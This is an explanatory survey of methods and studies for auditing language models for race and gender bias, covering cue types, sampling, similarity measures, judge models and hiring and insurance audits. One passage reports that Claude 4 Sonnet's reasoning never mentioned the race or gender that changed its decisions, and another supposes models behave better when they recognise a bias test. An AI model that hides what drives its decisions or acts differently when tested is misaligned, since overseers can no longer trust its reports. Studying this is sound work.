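Names can signal class as well as race. An employer might take Latoya or Tyrone as a sign of a poor family, and Bertrand and Mullainathan accept that, strictly speaking, they measured the effect of a name's "racial soundingness". To check whether class explained the gap in callbacks, they looked up the share of mothers of babies with each name who had finished high school. If class were the cause, names from better-educated families should have received more callbacks than other names of the same race and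 sex. In all four groups, the correlation between mothers' education and callbacks was negative but not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the class explanation, but each group had only nine names, and birth records do not show what employers inferred. The White names also came from unusually well-educated families, in which about 92% of mothers had finished high school, compared with 84% for White babies in general.

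An auditor of a language model can improve on this design by sending the same application under both names, as many times as necessary. This removes any difference between the CVs, but the names still have associations other than the person's group.

### What each cue carries

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of cue. It presents names and explicit labels as notes in a chatbot's memory of the user.

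| Cue | Example | What else it can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | a note that the user's name is Tyrone | class, age, religion, national origin |
| Explicit label | a note that the user is a Black male | a hint that race matters to the question |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | region, formality |
| Earlier conversation | questions about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power | topic, length, mood |

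One of their name lists has Bessie, Hattie and Minnie among the Black women's names and Kristyn and Stephani among the White women's, so a comparison could mix race with age. Another has Mamadou among the Black men's names and Yitzchok among the White men's, which adds national origin and religion. A name can also signal different groups in different places. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a set of bias tests, gives the example of Jean, a woman's name in English and a man's in French. It replaces names with characteristics associated with a group, such as wrinkles for age. But a characteristic can itself be relevant to the question, for instance if the question is about health.

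Dialect changes the wording of the request itself. Tonneau and colleagues used a language model to translate their prompts into African American Vernacular English, which many but not all Black Americans speak. A native speaker checked all 546 translated components and corrected two. The translations preserved every number but turned some city names into nicknames, such as Chi-Town for Chicago. For the White version, the researchers kept the original standard English prompts, because a distinctively White dialect would also have suggested a region or class.

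Earlier conversations are the most realistic of the four cues, since a chatbot often has them available, but they also change the prompt the most. They lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 182 or 288, depending on the source of the conversations. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) used this kind of cue before Tonneau and colleagues did. It notes that some users may state their identity outright in these conversations, and that the jump from the old topic to the test question could affect the answer.

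### One group, four cues

Tonneau and colleagues expanded 501 questions about health, salaries and legal rights into 14,440 prompts, then combined these with the cues to make 14.8 million. They selected questions whose correct answers did not depend on the user's race or gender. They tested Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off. The forced-choice tests required a yes or no for health and legal questions and a dollar figure for salary questions.

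For each prompt $p$ and cue $c$, they measured the shift

$$d_c(p)=\bar y_c(p)-\bar y_0(p),$$

where $\bar y_c(p)$ is the average answer with the cue and $\bar y_0(p)$ is the average answer without any cue. They then calculated how closely the shifts from two cues matched across prompts. A correlation of 1 means that the shifts rise and fall together perfectly.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
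|---|---|
| Different name lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Two sources of earlier conversations, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels, same race | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues, same race | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues, Black users | 0.49 |
| All pairs of different cue types, same race | 0.66 |
| Same cue, Black and White users | 0.98 |

The model's answers to a Black user identified by name were closer to those for a White user identified by name than to those for a Black user identified by dialect. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the answers depend more on how a prompt signals identity than on which group it signals.

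Black and White names produced shifts that correlated at about 0.99, much the same as the correlation for different name lists. Most of the shift must come from something that both sets of prompts share, perhaps the presence of a memory note. The 0.99 for different name lists therefore doesn't show that names are a dependable signal of race.

Two groups can receive different answers even when the correlation is near 1. Suppose Black names raise a model's salary advice on three prompts by \$1,000, \$2,000 and \$3,000, while White names raise it by \$2,000, \$3,000 and \$4,000. The correlation is exactly 1, but the model tells White users to ask for \$1,000 more every time. To measure such gaps, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users.

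In GPT-5.2's legal advice, this ratio ranged from 0.959 to 1.024, depending on the cue. With one cue, Black users were about 4% less likely than White users to be told that the law was on their side, and with another they were about 2% more likely. For race, and also for gender, eight of the nine combinations of model and task had at least two cues that produced gaps in opposite directions, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. Many of the gaps were only a few per cent, so a small effect of the cue was enough to reverse them.

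### What an audit with one cue can miss

To estimate how often a single cue would mislead an auditor, Tonneau and colleagues compared each cue with the direction that most cues indicated. Individual cues disagreed with that direction in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Dialect disagreed in six of the nine combinations, while names rarely did. However, the majority direction is not necessarily the true one. Names rarely disagreed with it partly because they had a large influence on it: three of the eight or so cue conditions in each combination were name lists that produced almost identical shifts.

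A finding of no difference is also ambiguous, because the model may not have detected the cue. Tonneau and colleagues checked this by asking each model to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often the models classified the user as Black when the prompt had a Black cue, and how each cue changed the text's reading level in US school grades.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 | OLMo2 | GPT-5.2 | Change in reading level |
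|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% | +1.6 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% | −0.7 |
| Names | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% | +4.5 to +5.1 |

OLMo2 never classified users as Black when they wrote in African American Vernacular English, yet the salaries it suggested to them were 8% lower than for the same prompts in standard English. Wording can apparently affect the answer without any explicit guess about race. The lower figure disadvantages a Black user who writes this way, whatever the mechanism.

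Tonneau and colleagues also found that answers followed the model's guess about the user's race more closely than the race the prompt was meant to signal. For example, GPT-5.2's salary advice was \$1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black rather than White, but only \$238 higher when the prompt was meant to signal a Black rather than a White user. This does not prove that the guess caused the difference, because the models recognised explicit labels far more often than other cues and the analysis did not adjust for the type of cue. Part of the \$1,239 may therefore be a response to labels.

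A second large comparison, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), tested six cues on seven models and found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues. It correlated the answers themselves, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes from the uncued answer. Answers to the same question tend to be similar whatever the cue, because the question largely determines them, so these high correlations need not contradict Tonneau and colleagues' results.

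The two studies agree that whether groups receive different answers depends on the cue. Weeber and colleagues made 24 comparisons, looking for differences by age, gender and race in eight sets of questions. They found a significant difference in 20 comparisons when the user stated their group in the prompt, but in only one when the system prompt gave the user's name. Real earlier conversations produced differences in nine, and another cue revealed exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. They suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement as a request to personalise the answer. If so, a test that uses explicit labels could exaggerate the differences that users normally encounter.

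If swapping Emma for James has no detectable effect on a model's output, an employer can report that result. But it doesn't rule out gender discrimination by the model, because other gender cues could still affect the output.

### "A White cartoonist"

Many bias tests insert a group label into a fixed sentence, called a template. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) found that this can produce strange results. They trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative, and tested them on three sets of templates with labels for six racial groups. For each group, they measured how often the models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative, and how often they misclassified negative or neutral sentences as positive. They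 compared each rate with the average across groups.

In a set of templates originally written for an Amazon study, most models mistook sentences about White people for negative ones unusually often. The second set used neutral definitions of occupations, such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." Only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models called the White versions negative more often, but every model called them positive less often. The third set gave similar but smaller differences. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked models to classify the Amazon sentences without extra training, so that training was probably not the cause.

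Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are really biased against White people. They attribute the apparent bias to markedness, the habit of stating a characteristic only when it departs from an assumed default. American texts often mention that a president or chief executive is Black but not that one is White. A sentence about "a White cartoonist" is therefore unusual, which may lead the model to misjudge it.

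Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The researchers found similar patterns for sentences about heterosexual people and men, who are also often treated as defaults. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) noted that other researchers had seen the same thing. For example, GPT-3 wrote text with lower sentiment when the prompt mentioned White race than when it mentioned most other races. These observations make the pattern more credible, but they do not identify its cause.

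Markedness also does not easily explain the results for African Americans. In many of the tests, sentences about them showed the same pattern as sentences about White people, although being Black is not an unstated default. An auditor who called the White result an artefact and the Black result a bias would need separate evidence for each. Another possible explanation is that models have learned negative associations with the explicit label "White" because it often appears in writing about racial conflict. One of the Amazon templates includes praise for "a splendid show of" a group's heritage. With "White" in the gap, many readers would suspect a racist slogan, and a negative classification might be reasonable. Learned associations would explain the cartoonist sentences less easily, so both they and markedness may contribute to the results.

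Kohankhaki and colleagues say that confirming their explanation would probably require training a model from scratch on text that states every group consistently. A first test that takes less compute would be to check whether an open-weight model makes more errors on sentences to which it assigns a lower probability. The problem may also be shrinking, since the false negative rate, averaged over the three sets, differed between groups by up to 21 percentage points in Llama-2-13B and 2 points in the newer Llama-3-8B. All of these models are small by current standards, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is unknown.

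### Several cues, unmarked controls and realistic prompts

Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several cues that people actually use and reporting each result along with the range, because an average would hide the reversals they found. The auditor must still decide what to conclude when the cues disagree, and *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* notes that the field lacks a system for reconciling conflicting results. Testing more cues also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model treats two groups identically, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant difference.

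A control with no racial label, such as "a cartoonist", can show whether the response to the White version, the Black version or both differs from the ordinary response. Kohankhaki and colleagues warn that unmarked text does not represent only the default group, and that the auditor may not know which group a model treats as the default. Tonneau and colleagues found that, without a cue, Llama-3.1 and OLMo2 classified nearly all users as White, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown". When the cue is a memory note, a second control could use an irrelevant note, such as the user's favourite colour, to measure the effect of adding any note.

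Realistic prompts avoid the odd wording of templates, but make differences harder to attribute to group membership. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) finds that models struggle to infer a user's group from a single earlier conversation, and that the resulting differences between groups are minimal. The topic of the conversation predicted the advice better than the user's group did. Groups differ in what they discuss, however, so topic can still partly stand in for group. Matching conversations by topic would remove this effect, but also part of how the groups differ in real use. Whether to match depends on whether the auditor wants to isolate the response to identity or measure the advice each group actually receives.

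For the employer, a name swap is fairly realistic because job applications contain names. Using many names for each gender, matched as far as possible for age and class, would make the result less dependent on Emma and James. If the model also reads cover letters, the employer needs a separate test of writing style.

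## How can two open-ended answers be compared?

Suppose the model assesses the same application 100 times under the name James Clarke and 100 times under Emma Clarke. It recommends an interview in 30 of James's assessments and 24 of Emma's. The standard error of this 6-point gap is also about 6 percentage points. Chance alone would often produce such a gap, so the employer cannot tell whether the name matters. With 1,000 assessments per name, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

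The employer cannot count whole texts like this, so it has to compare how much the answers differ when the name changes with how much they differ when the same prompt is repeated.

### Repeats and paraphrases

A model may also react to any change of wording, whether or not it concerns gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this with DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

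Repeats of the same prompt measure sampling noise, but they don't show how much a paraphrase changes the answer. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues gave two Llama models 100 patient descriptions for which gender should not affect treatment. They made four kinds of edit, such as swapping gender or adding expressive language, and asked three yes-or-no questions about care. The edit had a larger effect than sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. It also had a larger effect than a paraphrase in only two of those 14.

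The paraphrase has to change about as many tokens as the edit under test. On one of the three questions, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. A name swap alters very few tokens, so its effect would look small compared with that of a heavy rewrite. Paraphrases can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict and could hide a real effect of gender.

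A model can discriminate even if a gender swap changes its decisions no more often than a paraphrase does. For example, each might change 14% of decisions, but the swap might always change them to women's disadvantage. Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the direction of the change, using short biographies of professors and nurses. Qwen3-32B changed its guess about the person's profession only 0.7 percentage points more often after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. But making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%. For most biographies, the probability was so far from 50% that the guess stayed the same.

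These measurements used the probabilities of fixed answer options, which a written assessment does not have. The employer can still use the design by collecting assessments for the original prompt, a light paraphrase and the name swap, and rating them all the same way.

### Using the same random draws for both names

Researchers who control how a model samples its tokens can remove some of the noise instead of averaging over it. One way to sample is to add a random number $u_k$, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each candidate token $k$, and choose the token with the highest total:

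$$t=\arg\max_k\,(\log p_k+u_k).$$

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The software can then reuse the same random numbers at the same positions in another answer.

Suppose "recommend" has a probability of 60% and "hesitate" 40%, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of the word's probability gives totals of −0.31 and −0.42, so the model writes "recommend", which has the higher total. If a different name raises the probability of "recommend" to 70%, the model must write it again when the random numbers stay the same. If the name lowers it to 50%, the totals become −0.49 and −0.19, and the model writes "hesitate". With new random numbers, the word could have changed even if the probabilities had not.

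Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, used shared draws to compare different models, but their arithmetic also applies to one model and two names. Suppose the model may answer only "interview" or "reject", and chooses "interview" 30% of the time for James and 24% for Emma:

| | Separate draws | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|
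| Only James gets an interview | 22.8% | 6% |
| Only Emma gets an interview | 16.8% | 0% |
| Gap | 6 points | 6 points |
| Standard error with 100 pairs | 6.3 points | 2.4 points |

The gap is the same with separate draws, but it is harder to detect because more pairs differ by chance. Sharing draws is more useful for longer answers, since for one-word answers a researcher could read off the two probabilities. In Corvelo Benz and colleagues' experiments, it reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% when the two models were similar, but gave no reduction when they were very different. Changing a name should usually leave the probabilities similar, at least at first. Once the two answers have diverged, the shared draws apply to different sentences and help less.

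*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a divergence. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches a golden island and loses everything. The researchers renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the original random draws. The new story followed the old one as far as the island, where Maeve was reunited with her lost love instead.

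They also had the model invent census records and then changed each person's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. Before the change, the invented men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups would not have shown this.

Claims about individual records need more caution than claims about averages. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two ways of sampling can give every text the same probability and still disagree about what a particular text would have been after a change. In the table above, both columns are consistent with 30% for James and 24% for Emma, but they differ on how often a particular decision changes. The employer can report the 6-point gap under either method, but needs an assumption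 about the sampling to say that a specific rejection of Emma would have been an interview for James.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a case in which the model that ranks last of three under separate draws ranks first under shared draws, because the ranking depends on how often each model beats the others. An auditor who ranked three or more groups by such win rates could have the same problem. Shared draws require control over the sampling, so a model's provider could use them, but an auditor with text-only access could not.

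### Four measures and two changes

However the employer samples the assessments, somebody has to decide what counts as a difference between them. If the model writes "This applicant would make an excellent team leader" for James, then "This candidate would be superb at leading a team" is a harmless rewording for an equally qualified Emma, but "This applicant would make an excellent team assistant" is a harmful change.

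| Measure | Harmless rewording | "Leader" becomes "assistant" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | both positive | both positive |
| Word overlap | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Embedding similarity | probably high | probably high |
| Judge model | should find no difference in substance | should notice the lower role |

Word overlap here is the number of distinct words the two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. It ranks the two versions in the wrong order, with the harmful one scoring almost four times as similar to the original as the harmless one. Sentiment misses the change of role because both sentences are compliments. Embedding similarity handles synonyms better, but one changed noun may hardly affect it. A judge model can look for this kind of change if its instructions mention seniority.

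Simple measures can still detect some differences. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) compared the sentiment of answers to male and female versions of the same prompts. The scores overlapped almost entirely in most scenarios, but on a set of prompts about stereotypes, GPT-4o mini's answers to the male versions were clearly more positive. A gap in sentiment scores is much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than an overlap is of equal treatment, because an answer can be both friendly and condescending.

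Human readers can judge substance directly. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025), graders read pairs of answers to medical questions that differed in the patient described. They judged that the answers should not differ in 91% of the pairs. The answers in most pairs did differ in content, but the graders reported an overall bias rate of 26%. Counting every difference in content as bias would therefore have exaggerated the problem. However, reading every pair is too slow for an audit with thousands of them.

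### Similarity as a pass mark

Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built an automated test around text similarity. Their framework, CAFFE, borrows the structure of a test case from an international standard for software testing. For the employer, a test case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
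| Identifier | interview-name-01 |
| Prompt intent | ask for a recommendation |
| Context and history | no earlier conversation |
| Prompts | the application as Emma and as James |
| Test steps | write the prompts, collect the answers, score them |
| Test environment | model version and settings, such as temperature |
| Expected fairness level | similarity of at least 0.9 |
| Actual fairness level | the measured similarity |
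| Status | pass or fail |

CAFFE bases its prompts on 1,508 stereotypes, each recorded as a topic and two groups. For example, "emotional sensitivity, gay men, straight men" can become "How does emotional sensitivity affect the lived experiences of gay men?" and the same question about straight men. A language model writes 12 such pairs for each stereotype and type of request. The researchers chose 12 because further prompts added little new vocabulary.

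They tried three similarity measures on a sample of 10,858 pairs, with 0.9 as the pass mark. The results depended heavily on the measure. GPT-4o mini failed 75% of the tests under latent semantic analysis, which represents texts by the words that tend to occur together, but at most 6.32% under a measure based on embeddings from the language model BERT. Llama-2 failed 93% and Mistral-7B 89% under the first measure, but both failed fewer than 10% under the second.

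Parziale and colleagues adopted latent semantic analysis because it found the most "fairness bugs". This is a poor criterion without independent evidence of which answers were unfair, since a measure that failed every pair would find the most bugs. The same problem affects their comparison of CAFFE with METAL, an earlier testing framework. On Llama-2, CAFFE reported violations in 94% of toxicity tests and 99% of sentiment tests, compared with about 32% and 68% for METAL. CAFFE was stricter, but these figures do not show that it was more accurate.

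Two features of the design probably inflate the number of failures. The study does not report how often two answers to the same prompt would fall below 0.9, so an unknown share of the failures may be sampling noise. Some questions also call for different answers. For example, a good answer about gay men's experience might discuss stigma that straight men do not face. Parziale and colleagues accept that not every difference is unfair and leave the final judgement to a human tester.

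The test-case structure is worth keeping because it records the settings needed to repeat the test. The employer could replace the fixed pass mark with one based on repeated runs. For example, if 95% of pairs of assessments of Emma have a similarity above 0.7, 0.7 is a more sensible threshold than 0.9. The model would fail if clearly more than 5% of the Emma–James pairs fell below 0.7.

### Replaying real requests to ChatGPT

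OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of this kind described here, examined how ChatGPT treats its own users rather than people it assesses for someone else. ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory or in a profile the user writes, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of a user's chats.

The researchers took 1.1 million real English prompts and generated new answers under different names. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. A language model sorted the prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or a cover letter, in nine areas. These tasks covered about 30% of the requests, and the study also used a random sample of all chats. For each prompt, the chatbot answered under two names from each group, which gave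 four comparisons between any two groups.

GPT-4o acted as the judge. It received the request and two answers, but not the name that went with each answer. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. It judged each pair twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. When an earlier version of the test revealed the groups, GPT-4o judged almost any difference harmful, and often did so again after the researchers exchanged the group labels.

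Hiding the groups also made it possible to subtract the effect of chance. One request asked for projects for "ECE", an abbreviation that can refer to education or engineering. Suppose the model chooses each meaning half the time for everyone. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which a judge may call a harmful stereotype. In another 25%, the reverse will happen. The study therefore defines the harm rating as

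$$H=H_F-H_R,$$

where $H_F$ is the rate of pairs that match the stereotype and $H_R$ the rate of pairs that reverse it. Here the result is zero. If women instead got education 60% of the time, the two rates would be 30% and 20%, and the rating would be 10%.

For gender, the rating was below 0.1% on random chats for every model. It was highest on open-ended tasks, particularly story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The judge found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

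The rates are low but reflect more than noise. If names had no effect, forward and reverse stereotypes would be equally common, but across the 66 tasks the reverse rate for GPT-4o mini was about a tenth of the forward rate. The method also detected larger differences where the researchers expected them. On selected tasks, the ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times as high before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards preferred answers.

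A rate of 0.1% would still amount to 1,000 chats in every million in which the model has access to the user's name. The average also includes requests such as simple arithmetic, where a name can hardly matter, so the ratings for individual tasks are more informative. The result also depends on how the model receives the name. For GPT-4o mini, ratings were about twice as high when the name was in the chatbot's memory as when it was in the user's profile.

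### How far the judge agreed with people

To check GPT-4o as a judge, Eloundou and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers to public prompts, using 50 pairs for gender. The table shows how closely GPT-4o's ratings followed the average human rating, and how often the two agreed on the direction of the stereotype.

| Comparison | Correlation | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
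| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore well supported, but the generally lower ratings for racial stereotypes could partly result from the judge failing to detect stereotypes that people notice. Eloundou and colleagues tried six other judges and concluded that none agreed substantially better with people. Their figures suggest an exception for the Hispanic comparison, where Llama 3.1 405B's ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with people's, twice that of GPT-4o. An auditor should probably choose a judge separately for each comparison.

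The study also used GPT-4o to look for differences that nobody had specified in advance. The model read seven prompts at a time with their answers, suggested features that seemed to differ, merged duplicates and then checked every pair for each feature. Answers to women used simpler language in 52.1% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In stories, the main character more often had female pronouns when the user had a female name. But GPT-4o's ratings of simple language correlated at only 0.48 with human ratings, and the researchers call these results a proof of concept.

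The study tested only one cue, the name, and covered only English, two genders and four racial groups. Outsiders cannot repeat it on the same chats because the chats are private. However, OpenAI published the instructions that pass a profile to the model, so others can run the profile version of the test on their own prompts.

Later work has tried to make judging more dependable. *QuantiBias* (2026) tests whether compressing a model makes it more biased, and uses two judges from different companies. The judges' instructions distinguish an answer that endorses a stereotype from one that quotes or rejects it, and the researchers check the judges' labels against human ones. A compressed model fails if, for example, its endorsement rate rises by at least 3 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval for the rise lies above zero. This rule excludes rises that are too small to matter or that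 could be due to chance.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) labels roughly 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the demographic information changes what a correct answer requires, under a policy that the researchers developed with subject experts. With such labels, an auditor can allow justified differences and require similar answers only for the other pairs, which is not possible with CAFFE's single pass mark.

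### Bounding the probability of bias

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, propose a certificate that shows how confident an auditor can be that bias is rare, which an average rating does not show. The auditor defines a distribution of prompts, which is a rule for drawing them at random. Each draw produces a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention. The certificate gives upper and lower bounds, at a stated confidence level, on the probability that the model's answers to such a set are unbiased.

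A simplified case shows how a sample can support such a claim. Suppose the auditor draws 100 pairs at random and finds no bias in any of them. If the true probability of an unbiased pair is $p$, the chance of this result is $p^{100}$. That chance is at least 5% only if

$$p\ge 0.05^{1/100}=0.970.$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at least 97% of pairs from this distribution are unbiased. To show that fewer than 0.1% are biased, the auditor would need about 3,000 pairs with no biased ones.

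The guarantee covers only the distribution that the auditor chose. A certificate for applications with different names would not cover applications in different dialects. The choice of distribution can also make a model look better or worse. For example, Chaudhary and colleagues exposed weaknesses in leading models by adding easily generated text before the prompts. If the auditor labels each pair in isolation, chance differences will also count as bias because this method, unlike OpenAI's rating, does not subtract reverse stereotypes.

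The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If a judge model misses half of the biased pairs, a certificate that at most 3% are biased means only that at most 6% are. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) offers statistical guarantees that allow for an imperfect judge, using a set of human labels for calibration. Those guarantees hold only relative to the human labels, so they reflect any prejudice of the people who supplied them. The paper warns against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness.

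## What have the tests found, and does training remove the differences?

Two early tests found biases in opposite directions. In 2023, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published DiscrimEval, a set of scenarios in which a model must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people in some of them. In 2024, Stanford researchers asked models for advice involving people with different names, and the advice disadvantaged people with names associated with Black women.

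The different tasks could explain the difference in sign. Loans and jobs are familiar subjects of discrimination law, so a model may have learned to avoid disadvantaging minorities and may overcorrect. A question about what price to offer a seller lacks that clear link to discrimination law, and the answer may reflect associations between names and wealth in the training text. The sign also depends on whose interests the auditor scores. A low suggested offer is good for the buyer who asked for advice and bad for the seller named in the prompt. The type of cue may also matter, since DiscrimEval states race and gender outright in one version and signals them through names in another. However, later hiring tests show that a name can also produce an advantage for Black people.

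### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) began with hiring tests in which models showed almost no bias. They gave each model real IT résumés under names that signalled different races and genders, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. For the four open-weight models, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less.

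They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

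Interview rates also affect how large a gap looks. A name that multiplies the odds of an interview by 1.5 raises a 50% interview rate to 60%, but raises a 2% rate only to about 3%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test. An auditor should report the interview rates along with the gap, because a model that rejects almost everyone will appear fair.

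Removing names does not solve the problem. In a further test, where résumés had no names but listed membership of a college's alumni network, open-weight models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. A correction derived from separate data on race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause, although a college can signal more than race.

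Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even in conditions with a significant gap. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet more closely in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Sampling noise may explain some of the 63 changes but is unlikely to explain the average gap. An employer who reads the reasoning behind Emma Clarke's assessment could therefore find only sensible reasons about her experience and still not know whether her name affected the assessment.

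The results for simple and realistic prompts may differ because models recognise standard bias tests and behave better on them. This experiment cannot establish that, because the realistic prompts also differed in length and content.

Since instructions against bias were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried a form of activation steering. They found a direction $u$ along which the models' activations for two groups differ, and moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint $b$ on that direction:

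$$v' = v-\bigl(\langle v,u\rangle-b\bigr)u.$$

If the averages for the two groups were 2 and 4, every activation would move to 3. The method cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. Scores on a standard exam of general knowledge fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires the model's weights.

Models do not always favour Black candidates. *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues' study of insurance claims, cites an audit in which An and colleagues gave five models about 361,000 randomly generated résumés. The models favoured women but penalised Black men.

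### An insurance audit with four gender options

Huang and colleagues tested whether the result of an audit depends on the gender options and the other information in the prompt. They gave six models 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the accident and details of the vehicle. The gender field contained Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified. The prompt also included the claimant's name, a written account of the accident, both or neither. This made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 evaluations across the six models. The models estimated the claim amount, decided whether the claim was eligible and rated the damage.

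None of the six models treated men and women significantly differently when the prompt included the name and written account, so an audit that made only that comparison with only that prompt would have passed them all. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed significant differences in other conditions. GPT-4o estimated amounts \$128 to \$288 higher for Not Specified claimants when the prompt included a name. That difference disappeared without the name, and GPT-4o favoured Non-binary claimants over men. GPT-4o had seven significant differences, compared with one for the newer GPT-5. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none.

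"Not Specified" means the claimant has not disclosed a gender, so the \$128 to \$288 difference does not show that GPT-4o favours a particular gender. It would still be a problem for an insurer, because two people with the same damage could receive different amounts depending on whether they disclosed a gender.

Four gender options form six pairs, so four prompt versions and three outcomes give 72 possible comparisons per model. Without a correction for multiple tests, an unbiased model would show three or four significant differences by chance. Huang and colleagues recommend auditing every new version of a model with such a correction.

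### How often answers change and whom the changes favour

Companies also use language models to assess the work of call-centre staff. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models on 3,000 real call transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent acknowledged the customer's concern, and wrote coaching notes with scores. When the researchers changed any of 13 characteristics of the agent or the call, the yes-or-no answers changed in 5.4% to 13.0% of comparisons, depending on the model.

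These figures are weaker evidence of discrimination than they might seem, because only four of the 13 characteristics concern identity: gender, ethnicity, religion and disability. The largest effects, up to 16.4%, came from adding information about the agent's past performance. Other changes concerned style, and some of these could justify a different judgement. For example, an agent who says "I am so incredibly sorry to hear that" instead of "I see" arguably does more to acknowledge a concern. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues believe such differences should not affect the verdict. They also found that telling the models to be fair made the judgements only modestly more consistent.

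A reversal rate also doesn't show who benefits, and neither does the study's measure for scores:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i-s_i'|,$$

where $s_i$ and $s_i'$ are the scores for two versions of call $i$. If a change of name raises half of the scores by 4 points and lowers the other half by 4, the measure is 4, although neither group does better on average. Sampling noise alone could produce such a result.

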